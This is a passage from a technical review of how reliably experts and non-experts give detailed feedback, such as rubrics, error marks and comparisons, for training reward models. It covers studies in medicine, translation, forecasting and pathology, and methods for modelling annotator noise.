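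Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, got a less favourable result for images generated from text. They had nine people score each of about 5,000 images from 1 to 4, and averaged the scores into one overall score per image. One reward model learned to predict this score directly. Others predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was photorealistic, distorted or funny and whether it matched the verbs in the prompt, and then combined them with a weighted sum. The direct model predicted people's scores for new images better, even with the same number of training images. Its advantage was larger when the models had the same labelling budget, because the researchers assumed that each attribute cost as much to label as the overall score.

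Judging criteria separately took less time than assumed when people later compared images. The overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, and judging eight separate attributes took 186 seconds in total, which is 3.5 times as long rather than eight times.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

- **Who judged the details.** People marked the errors for Wu and colleagues, while AI models supplied the attributes for Collins and colleagues. The result for images therefore doesn't show that detailed human feedback is unhelpful.
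- **Whether the details mattered.** A false sentence is clearly a fault in a factual answer, but a funny or bright image may be good or bad.
- **Where the rewards applied.** Wu and colleagues rewarded separate parts of an answer, which helps with credit assignment, while each attribute applied to a whole image. In a separate experiment on toxic language, they used the same automatic classifier for both versions and changed only whether it rewarded each sentence or the whole text. Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity further, from 0.130 to 0.081.
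- **What counted as success.** Wu and colleagues mostly counted the same errors they had trained on. Collins and colleagues tested predictions of the overall score, which the direct model had learned from.

Neither experiment found a clear difference in what people preferred overall, so the results are closer than they first appear. When Collins and colleagues used each reward model to select images, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5%.

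Collins and colleagues then tested how much the choice of attributes matters. They replaced people's scores with an artificial rule that labelled an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on these three attributes made better predictions than one trained only on the overall judgement. Adding the other attributes hardly helped, and using only the irrelevant ones made predictions much worse. Separate criteria can therefore work better than an overall judgement, but only if they include what people care about, which the developer may not know in advance.

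### Do yes-or-no criteria remove disagreement?

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, offers a large test. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. In a separate part of the dataset, 186 physicians judged whether responses met individual criteria from a standard set of 34. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 yes-or-no judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response in one conversation.

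Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Their agreement of about 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in the labels to differences in how strict physicians were and 15.8% to differences in how hard the criteria were to meet. The remaining 81.8% depended on neither. The small differences in strictness are an advantage of yes-or-no criteria. Experts who scored paintings from 1 to 5 used the scale very differently from one another, but the physicians' differences in strictness needed little correction. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

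The 81.8% they interpret as noise in how physicians judged particular cases overstates that noise, because their model has no term for the case and so the figure also includes real differences in whether responses met a criterion. The kappa can roughly separate the two, since for yes-or-no labels it is approximately the share of variance that two judges have in common. If two physicians share 36% of the variance, and 16% comes from the criterion, about 20% reflects differences between responses that both recognised. That leaves roughly 60% for disagreement about particular cases.

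A yes-or-no question still requires a threshold. For example, physicians may disagree about whether telling a patient to see a doctor "if things get worse" explains when to seek help. As expected, they disagreed most about responses of middling quality and rarely about clearly good ones, although part of this pattern is built into the calculation. Models and experts can also set different thresholds. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language models agreed with 89% to 98% of experts' verdicts that a research plan failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of their verdicts that it met one. The researchers suspect that experts were more willing than the models to accept plans that only partly met a criterion.

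### Missing information and unclear wording

HealthBench also labels some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Physicians assigned these labels separately from the verdicts on the responses.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

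Missing or unclear information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. True medical ambiguity barely changed them (odds ratio 1.01). Physicians can agree that a response handles an open medical question well, but they find it harder to agree on whether the response suits a patient whose age or symptoms they have to guess.

This suggests that developers should improve the case they show experts before rewriting the criteria. An engineer can't reliably judge whether an agent "made only the necessary changes" if she doesn't know what the user asked for. Giving her the original request may help more than defining "necessary" in more detail.

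Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, but the practical effect could be larger than one would guess from that figure. If supplying the missing information lowered disagreement in the third group to the level of the others, the overall rate in these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the comparison is observational. Conversations that lack context also tend to have different criteria, such as whether the response should have asked for more information, which physicians may find harder to judge in any conversation.

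The small number of physicians per case also limits the analysis. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement was one against one. If 90% of all physicians would call a criterion met, two chosen at random would still disagree 18% of the time. If physicians were evenly divided, two chosen at random would agree half the time. A single split therefore doesn't show whether a case is contested, and even a perfect measure of how contested each case was would predict individual splits poorly. This may be part of why medical specialty, wording and the other features Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained so little.

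No physician judged the same case twice either, so the data can't distinguish a lasting difference of opinion from a slip the physician would correct the next day. More physicians per case would show how opinion is divided, and repeat judgements would show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, so rewriting the worst of the 34 criteria would probably not have helped much. But these were consensus criteria, and a developer's first draft could well contain worse ones.

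Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested rewriting directly, though with five language models as judges. One of the models rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most. On HealthBench, this raised neither the models' agreement with one another nor their agreement with physicians. On news summaries, alpha between the models rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim didn't ask any physicians to use the rewritten criteria, so physicians might respond differently to clearer wording.

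Criteria that refer to observable events may be easier to judge. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) studied agents that turn design files into working web pages. Three language models judged the same 92 runs with two rubrics, one with eight criteria written by a language model and one with four criteria written by four experienced front-end engineers. The engineers' criteria described events that a judge could find in the record, such as creating a file of shared colours and styles before building the components. Average agreement between the judges (weighted kappa) was 0.46 with the model-written rubric and 0.60 with the engineers' rubric.

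The comparison doesn't show that observability caused the improvement, because the author, number and subject of the criteria all changed. The judges also scored each criterion from 1 to 5 instead of marking it met or not met. Even among the engineers' criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for component structure to 0.67 for checking the finished build, so expert authorship alone didn't make judgements consistent.

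One human expert also compared finished pages side by side. The expert and the models broadly agreed on which agents were better, but their agreement on individual runs was close to chance. Kappa was 0.08 for the models' scores of the finished page and 0.06 for their scores of the process. Like the labels for failed steps, these scores can be used to rank agents but are a poor basis for rewarding individual runs.

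### Rubrics as a training reward

Training with rubrics requires so many verdicts that developers usually have models give them, even when experts wrote the criteria. The choice of judge model affects the result. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with the same rubrics but five different model judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did.

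Yin and colleagues published a method in November 2026 for leaving out criteria that the judge can't apply consistently. For each prompt, the model in training writes 16 responses, and a model judge gives five yes-or-no verdicts on every criterion for each response. A useful criterion gets the same verdict each time the judge sees the same response, but different verdicts for different responses. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, the reliability of the average of K verdicts is

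$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

Reliability is the share of variation in the averages that reflects stable differences between responses. With five verdicts, a φ of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.83, and a φ of one sixth gives 0.5. The method estimates the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least 0.5 for a given prompt, and leaves the criterion out for that prompt if this probability is below 0.55. It never drops criteria with weights of 8 or more, positive or negative, so an important safety criterion stays in even if the judge applies it inconsistently.

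With medical rubrics written by physicians, the method raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%. Dropping the same share of criteria at random lowered it to 43.1%. A stricter threshold that removed about a quarter of the criteria gave 44.6%, also worse than keeping them all. Noisy criteria evidently still contain useful information, as the break-even rule would suggest, and a developer who sets the reliability threshold too high loses that information.

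The researchers also show that consistency does not guarantee agreement with human experts. Removing the randomness from the judge's answers made its verdicts more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it was allowed to reason at length.

Human experts only checked the results. For 100 training examples from each of two benchmarks, two experts labelled every criterion for every response, and a third settled disagreements. When checking the new method, they could choose "drop" instead of "pass" or "fail" if a criterion shouldn't count for that response. On PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, they dropped 13% to 15% of the items. If the rubric had allowed only yes or no, they would have had to answer all of these, and two careful experts might well have answered differently. Offering "not applicable" is an easy way to avoid some unreliable labels.

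Yin and colleagues report that their main judge's agreement with experts on PRBench rose from 72% to 96%, but dropping criteria can't explain all of this gain. Confusions between pass and fail fell by 26 percentage points, from 28% of items to 2%. The method dropped only 15% of items and doesn't change the verdicts on the rest, so it can account for at most 15 of those points. The experts' total numbers of pass, fail and drop labels also differ between model judges, even though the items were the same, so the experts may not have labelled them independently of the models' verdicts.

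A blind comparison gives more convincing evidence that the trained model improved than the thousands of detailed labels do, because the experts couldn't tell which answer the method had produced. They saw pairs of answers, in random order, from models trained with and without the method, and gave one coarse verdict per pair. They preferred the answer from the model trained with the method in 72 of 100 medical pairs and the other answer in 9. On legal and financial questions, the count was 79 to 18.

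## Can experts give finer judgements than other people?

If experts can give detailed judgements more reliably than other people, a developer could avoid much of the trade-off between precision and reliability by hiring experts. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where professionals and non-professionals have judged the same texts at different levels of detail.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

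*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) studied ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, all taken from WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. Humans produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

Crowd workers scored every passage from 0 to 6, and six professional translators per language pair used the same scale. Six other professionals per pair used a much more detailed method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted up to five errors in each passage and gave each one a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity. Each major error deducted five points, and most minor errors deducted one.

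The published rankings show how often each group ordered two sets the same way as the MQM professionals did. Guessing would match them about half the time.

| Judges and scale | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters, 0 to 100 | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

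Professionals who gave one coarse score ranked the systems almost the same way as professionals who marked every error. Crowd workers using the same coarse scale did much worse on Chinese. For ranking systems, the raters' expertise therefore mattered more than how detailed their judgements were.

The MQM ranking is not an independent ground truth, but both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. One of the human sets was a deliberately free paraphrase, which WMT's original raters had ranked last of ten. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check. If so, this is a bias that hiring more crowd workers wouldn't remove.

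Detail mattered more for single passages, where the two professional groups' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM separates similar systems better. Two of the Chinese systems differed by 0.04 points on the coarse scale and 0.29 points on MQM. These units are not comparable, but as a share of the distance between the best and worst sets, the gaps are 9% and 12%, so MQM's advantage is slight.

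Some of the professionals applied MQM more strictly than others. For Chinese, the strictest deducted an average of 6.27 points per passage and the most lenient 3.50. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of these professionals was 0.584 for German and 0.412 for Chinese, which was still significantly better than with simpler scoring methods.

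### Do professionals mark the same errors twice?

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a faster method called ESA. Annotators highlight errors and label them major or minor, without choosing an error category as MQM requires. They then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their own marks in view. Bilingual speakers and translators used ESA on English-to-German translations, while professionals experienced in MQM used MQM on the same translations. Each method agreed with an earlier, very careful MQM study about which system was better in 94.9% of 78 pairs. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per passage with ESA and 49 with MQM, so leaving out the categories saved time without making the ranking worse.

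Two months later, the annotators judged the same translations again. The table shows how often the MQM professionals repeated their own marks.

| What had to match | Repeated |
|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 29.3% |
| Error and severity | 16.9% |
| Error, severity and category | 11.6% |
| Error, severity and subcategory | 8.4% |

Some of the fall is inevitable because each row adds a condition. But even the figure in the first row is low for experienced professionals judging the same text. Many of the missing marks were probably oversights. When the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words, the MQM professionals marked the nonsense only 76% of the time.

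It is unclear whether ESA or MQM makes people more consistent with themselves. Repeated ESA scores had a higher correlation than repeated MQM scores (0.40 against 0.19) but a lower rank correlation (0.15 against 0.21).

Two groups of professionals can also differ greatly in how many errors they mark. Professionals marked 3.37 errors per passage in the earlier MQM study and 0.53 in this one. A developer who hires experts and gives them a good protocol still doesn't know how strict they will be.

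Time may explain part of such differences. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) compared three groups who judged English-to-Russian translations.

| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators, no translation degree required | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
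| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, but WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. The professionals' scores also separated eight systems into seven statistically distinct groups, whereas WMT's scores separated them into two.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol, because the first two groups both used ESA. But those groups found errors at about the same rate, a little over one per minute, so the in-house evaluators may have found more only because they looked for longer. The professionals had even more time and used a different protocol with five levels of severity. The study didn't test professionals at 34 seconds or WMT's annotators at six minutes, so it can't separate the effect of skill from that of time.

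A later study by an overlapping team, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), used the same protocol for experts and non-experts. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each source text. Fluent English speakers with no training in translation marked the same translations. The first column of results below combines the share of an expert's marks that another person also made with the share of that person's marks that the expert also made. Identical sets of marks would score 100.

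| Compared with an expert | Match on all errors | Expert's serious errors found | Same translation ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 45.5 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained, both translations together | 42.8 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Untrained, one translation at a time | 37.7 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT's annotators, using ESA | 20.6 | 26.6% | 42.7% |

The experts judged both translations together, so the first two rows are the fairest comparison. Expertise improved the match on all errors by only 2.7 points, about half as much as the untrained annotators gained from seeing both translations. The difference was larger for serious errors, of which experts found about ten percentage points more. These gaps may overstate the benefit of expertise, because the experts' own marks were the standard.

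Language models can now match experts on this task. A combination of three models scored 52.1 on all errors, higher than another expert, at about a twentieth of the cost. It was slightly worse than the expert at ranking pairs of translations, at 69.3%.

### How fine a scale can forecasters use?

Forecasts, unlike translations, can be checked against what happens. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which people gave numerical probabilities for geopolitical events. Rounding the probabilities to a few levels that correspond to phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained real information.

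The benefit of detail should depend on how good the forecaster is. Suppose an event has a true probability p, and the forecaster reports q. If the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can reduce only the second term, the avoidable error. Rounding to steps of width w adds about w²/12 to it, for the same reason that rounding affected the engineer's scores. Steps of 20 percentage points add 0.0033. For a forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 20 points, the avoidable error rises from 0.040 to 0.043, or by 8%. For one who is typically off by 5 points, it more than doubles, from 0.0025 to 0.0058.

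The tournament's results fit this calculation. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy when their probabilities were rounded to the nearest 20 points, while the tournament's best forecasters lost accuracy even when theirs were rounded to the nearest 5. Experts could make much finer useful distinctions, though there was still a limit to how fine.

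The organisers had picked these forecasters for their earlier accuracy. A developer can select experts this way only if their judgements can later be checked. Job titles and years of experience are weaker evidence that someone can tell a 65 from a 70.

### When specialists agree on the order but not the category

Doctors often have to sort conditions that vary continuously into a few categories. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists each judged 60 biopsies. A panel of three experienced specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case.

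| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the ducts) | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| All cases | 75.3% |

The overall figure would be higher in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia lies between benign tissue and cancer, so pathologists can err in either direction. Of their judgements of atypia, 35% were too mild and 17% too severe. All three panel members agreed on only 75% of cases before discussing them, so the reference itself depended on resolving disagreements between experts. Experience helped somewhat, since pathologists who saw fewer breast biopsies each week disagreed with the reference more often.

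Experts who disagree about categories can agree much more about severity. Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of the retina in premature babies, and doctors judge its severity partly by how swollen and twisted the blood vessels look. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six specialists to classify 34 images as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus". Their average weighted kappa was only 0.27. The same specialists compared the images in pairs, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.84.

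The two figures overstate the contrast, because each ranking pools many comparisons per image while each classification is a single judgement. Still, the result makes sense if the specialists saw similar differences in severity but drew the line for "plus" in different places. Asking for only three categories made the experts look unreliable, although they could put 34 images in a fairly consistent order. A developer could use such rankings directly to tell which attempts are better, but would still need the experts to agree on a threshold to tell which are safe to release.

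Ordering the images may not have required much expertise either. On a larger set of 100 images, rankings by experts and non-experts had an average correlation of 0.97. After some training, non-experts might therefore be able to rank an agent's attempts, leaving experts to set the threshold, but this extrapolates from images of blood vessels to records of 150 steps.

### Trained annotators and specialised teachers

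Direct comparisons of experts and outsiders are rarer in AI training. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), two groups judged 209 pairs of responses from a language model. One group was highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of annotation training, and the other was people hired from the general public. For each pair, each group said which response was better or called them equal.

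The groups gave the same answer for 70% of pairs and opposite answers for only 4.5%. In the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how large a difference must be to count, much like the specialists' disagreement about "plus". Mistaking a small difference for a tie harms a reward model much less than preferring the wrong response.

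The experiment doesn't show that the trained group was more reliable, because Yan and colleagues didn't measure agreement within either group. They also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, mainly ones on which the two groups had disagreed. It agreed with the trained group on 64% and with the outside group on 44%. This slightly favours the trained group, but GPT-4 could share that group's biases. GPT-4's 64% is lower than the outside group's 70%, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 was a worse judge, because it saw harder pairs.

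An expert may also be reliable on only part of a task. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add this to the usual model of comparisons by giving each teacher a reliability β that depends on the pair being compared:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\beta\,(R(B) - R(A))\right)}$$

Suppose attempt A's reward is 1 higher than attempt B's. An engineer who specialises in databases might have a β of 3 when judging a database change, and would choose A 95% of the time. Her β might be only 0.2 when judging a web page's design, and she would then choose A 55% of the time. A standard reward model uses the same β for every comparison, so it gives her near-guesses about web pages the same weight as her expert judgements about databases.

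Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the consequences with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of a task. A simulated walking robot ended with an average reward of 259 when the program picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it picked the most reliable teacher for each one. On a pole-balancing task the average rose from 396 to 756, but results varied so much over the five runs that this gain is less certain.

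The program had every teacher's β, which no developer knows for real people. Some pairs combined behaviour from two regions, so no teacher judged them well. The same could happen when an engineer has to decide whether a good database change outweighs a bad web page. Separate criteria might help, because a developer could send each one to the right specialist, but somebody would still have to decide how much each criterion counts.

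### What helps experts to be both detailed and consistent?

Shared definitions are the condition that has been tested most directly. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations with the original ESA method and with a revised version. The revision described what each range of scores meant, added a detailed tutorial and replaced the 0-to-100 scale with steps of five points. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 points with the original method to 13.4 with the revised one.

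If the noise follows a bell curve, the coarser steps of five points lose less than 2% of the information, because a typical difference of 13.4 points between two people implies a standard deviation of about 12 points for each. The researchers made all the changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the definitions. When the translators scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by only 5.5 points on average. They may have remembered some of their earlier scores, but the gap between 5.5 and 13.4 suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in personal standards.

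Seeing several translations together also helped. In a larger campaign, Zouhar and colleagues showed translators between one and four translations of the same text at a time. When translators saw three instead of one, the average difference between them fell from 20.0 points to 17.0, and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. A fourth translation brought no further gain. The translators didn't become more consistent with themselves, so seeing several translations probably helped mainly by giving them a common standard of comparison. This fits the improvement among the untrained annotators in *Beyond Prompts*, and it suggests showing an engineer several attempts at the same task before she scores any of them. This may work less well for long trajectories, because three records of 150 steps are harder to keep in view than three paragraphs.

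WMT's own methods have changed along these lines. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that WMT collected 0-to-100 scores until 2023, mostly from non-experts. By 2025 it was using professional annotators and ESA for most languages, with MQM for two language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) made contrastive ESA its standard for testing automatic evaluators. The organisers have kept the error marks but dropped most of the categories, on which professionals had been least consistent with themselves.

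In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed and edited earlier MQM marks made by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system. The marks improved, mostly because the reviewers found errors that the first pass had missed. But reviewers can also accept doubtful labels too easily, as the safety labels in *ATBench* suggested, so agreement after a review is not evidence that two experts would have agreed independently.

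Feedback on past judgements plausibly explains why good forecasters can use such fine scales, but the evidence here is indirect. Everyone in the tournament could learn from how events turned out, including the forecasters who gained little from fine distinctions. A developer could isolate the effect by giving half of his engineers the results of hidden tests after each verdict and checking whether their later scores became more accurate. The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* agreed more after a practice round, but they were also labelling different trajectories by then.

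The benefit of observable evidence is also mostly inferred. Experts agreed more on serious translation errors than on errors in general, and physicians disagreed about twice as often when a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. In both comparisons, the material being judged differed as well as the evidence. A cleaner test would give the same engineers the same trajectories with and without the test logs and the user's original request, and compare how often they named the same failed step.

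## How can a learning system cope with unreliable detail?

Shared definitions and better evidence make experts more consistent, but some errors always remain. A developer can give the reward model an estimate of how noisy each kind of judgement is, combine several experts' answers with a more careful method than averaging, or choose questions that the experts can answer. These remedies work well against noise but much less well against bias, which becomes more dangerous once an agent trains on the resulting reward.

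### Modelling the noise

Daniels-Koch and Freedman added a reliability β to the usual model of comparisons. Researchers often call it the *rationality coefficient*, and it applies to any judgement in which an expert picks one option from a set. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the model gives that option the probability

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where the sum covers all the options. An expert with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the best option. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward multiplied by β.

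The value of β determines how much the reward model should learn from one answer. Suppose a developer knows that one of two attempts is better by 1 but has no idea which, and an engineer chooses attempt A. Her true β is 1, so she picks the better attempt 73% of the time. The table shows what the developer concludes from her choice if he assumes different values of β. The last column is the average of −log₂ of the probability he then gives to the better attempt. Before she answers, this average is 1 bit.

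| Assumed β | Probability he gives to her choice | Average remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.94 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 1.23 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.88 bits |

If he assumes 0.2, he learns less than half of what her answer could teach him. If he assumes 3, he does worse than if he had ignored her, because he is 95% sure of answers that are wrong 27% of the time.

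A wrong β does little harm when all the feedback consists of comparisons by equally reliable people. Only the product of β and the reward difference affects the probabilities, so the reward model can compensate by scaling every reward up or down. The value of β matters when the model combines feedback from people or sources that differ in reliability, or when something else fixes the scale of the rewards.

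Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to estimate β instead of assuming a value. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid by demonstrating a good route, comparing two routes, or deciding where along a route a robot should stop. For each kind of feedback, the researchers collected 20 examples based on known reward functions and found the β that made them most probable. They then used that β to learn an unknown reward function from five new examples. When people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the common default of 1, and nearly as good as the true β.

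Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. The researchers prove that if a person always chooses the best option, no other reward function explains her choices better than the true one, whatever β the program assumes. But if she makes a mistake, the probability of that mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise developers who can't measure β to guess low.

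In a study with seven people, the researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the fitted values also showed which kind was more useful.

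### When a comparison teaches more than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are reliable. A demonstration can convey more because the expert chooses from everything she could have done. When people were less reliable (low β), comparisons carried more information, even when people were equally reliable at demonstrating and comparing.

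Suppose a developer wants to know which of two bug repairs an engineer prefers. Her preferred repair has a reward of 1 and every other repair has a reward of 0. If she compares the two with a β of 1, her answer carries 0.16 bits of information. If she instead writes a repair, choosing among 100 possible ones with the same β, she produces one of the two only 3.7% of the time, and her demonstration carries 0.006 bits on average. With a β of 10, both kinds of feedback carry almost 1 bit. When there are more than two possible preferences to distinguish, a reliable demonstration can carry more than one bit, which is the most a comparison can carry.

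The researchers' results suggest that collecting demonstrations first and refining the reward with comparisons afterwards is the wrong order for experts who demonstrate badly. Some developers always use this order, and the researchers cite *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) as an example.

A fitted β can't describe every kind of error. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who gave too little weight to later rewards and with people who judged a route by its most intense moment, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, the fitted model often did much worse than one given the exact bias. An engineer who habitually expects risky repairs to work makes errors in one direction, and lowering β gives her feedback less weight without correcting that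 bias.

Measuring β is also awkward because the person has to give feedback as if the researchers' chosen reward function were her own. For coding agents, engineers could more naturally judge some attempts whose results are already known from hidden tests.

### Six kinds of feedback under noise

In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of flawed behaviour, "descriptions" (which assign a value to a group of similar situations), and comparisons between two such groups. They trained reward models on up to 10,000 pieces of each kind, then used those models to train agents on simulated driving and robot-control tasks.

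On two simulated running and walking robots, noise reduced the match between learned and true rewards less for descriptions than for ratings or comparisons. One likely reason is that a description applies to a single moment, while a rating or comparison covers up to 50 steps, so the reward model has to infer which steps mattered. But the researchers had to choose a separate noise scale for each kind of feedback, so equal noise settings may not correspond to equally difficult judgements for people. They also acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect from real people.

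Moderate noise sometimes produced better agents, particularly with corrections, although it made the reward models less accurate. The researchers suggest that noise mostly obscured small differences, so the reward model learned mainly from clear ones. More generally, the accuracy of a reward model was a poor predictor of agent performance. On one task, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards matched the true rewards badly. On another, agents performed poorly despite a good match. Developers comparing forms of feedback should therefore train agents on each, not just check the reward models.

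Averaging the six reward models' predictions worked as well as the best single kind of feedback on one robot but no better than the average kind on another.

### Why averaging people's answers wastes detail

A developer who has several judges usually averages their answers or takes a vote. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) show in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that this wastes information when the answers are detailed. They asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. The workers answered on an eleven-point scale from −5 to 5. The task was to use the answers of some of 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered a question.

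The simple method, *regularised averaging*, estimates the share of people who give a score of y or lower as

$$Q(y) = \gamma\, Q_0(y) + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\text{panel members scoring } y \text{ or lower}}{\text{size of panel}}$$

Q₀ is the typical distribution of answers across all questions, and γ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. The alternative was a small neural network that learned from past questions how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

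| Possible answers | Fewer people needed by the learned method |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 17 instead of 18 |
| 5 | 44% |
| 11 | 54% |

The formula explains the pattern because, to estimate how many people answered 0 or lower, averaging only counts whether each panel member did so. A −1 therefore counts the same as a −5. Suppose one member normally answers −4. A −1 is high for her and suggests that many other people answered above 0, but averaging still counts it as a negative answer. The neural network receives both the score and who gave it, so it can take her habits into account. Two-way answers have no such detail to lose. Standardising each rater's scores, as Kreutzer and colleagues did for translations, is a simpler way to use the same kind of information.

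Kagrecha and colleagues derived the two-way and five-way answers from the eleven-point scores instead of asking people those questions. For the two-way version, they randomly assigned neutral scores to one side or the other. The experiment therefore compares ways of combining answers, but it can't show whether people would have answered a coarser question more consistently.

The savings were smaller for tasks closer to training a reward model. With error measures based on those developers use for reward models, the learned method needed 36% fewer people for eleven-point answers and 29% fewer for five-point answers. The method also needs extra answers to learn from. In the paper's example, averaging 20 five-point scores on each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 scores. The learned method needs 14 scores per item, plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 in total, which is 20% fewer.

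This calculation assumes that the same people judge every item. If each engineer sees only a few trajectories, the network has less data on her habits and many missing answers to handle. The method also predicts what a larger group would say, so it will repeat any mistake that the whole group makes.

### Learning whom to trust

If experts differ greatly in reliability, a reward model can estimate each one's reliability while it learns the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) tested an early version of this approach with eight simulated trainers in a small game of Pac-Man. The program estimated how often each trainer gave correct feedback, and its estimates converged to the true values, which ranged from 20% to 90%. A trainer who was right 20% of the time proved as useful as one who was right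 80% of the time, because the program learned to reverse the first trainer's answers. Learning suffered severely when the program instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time.

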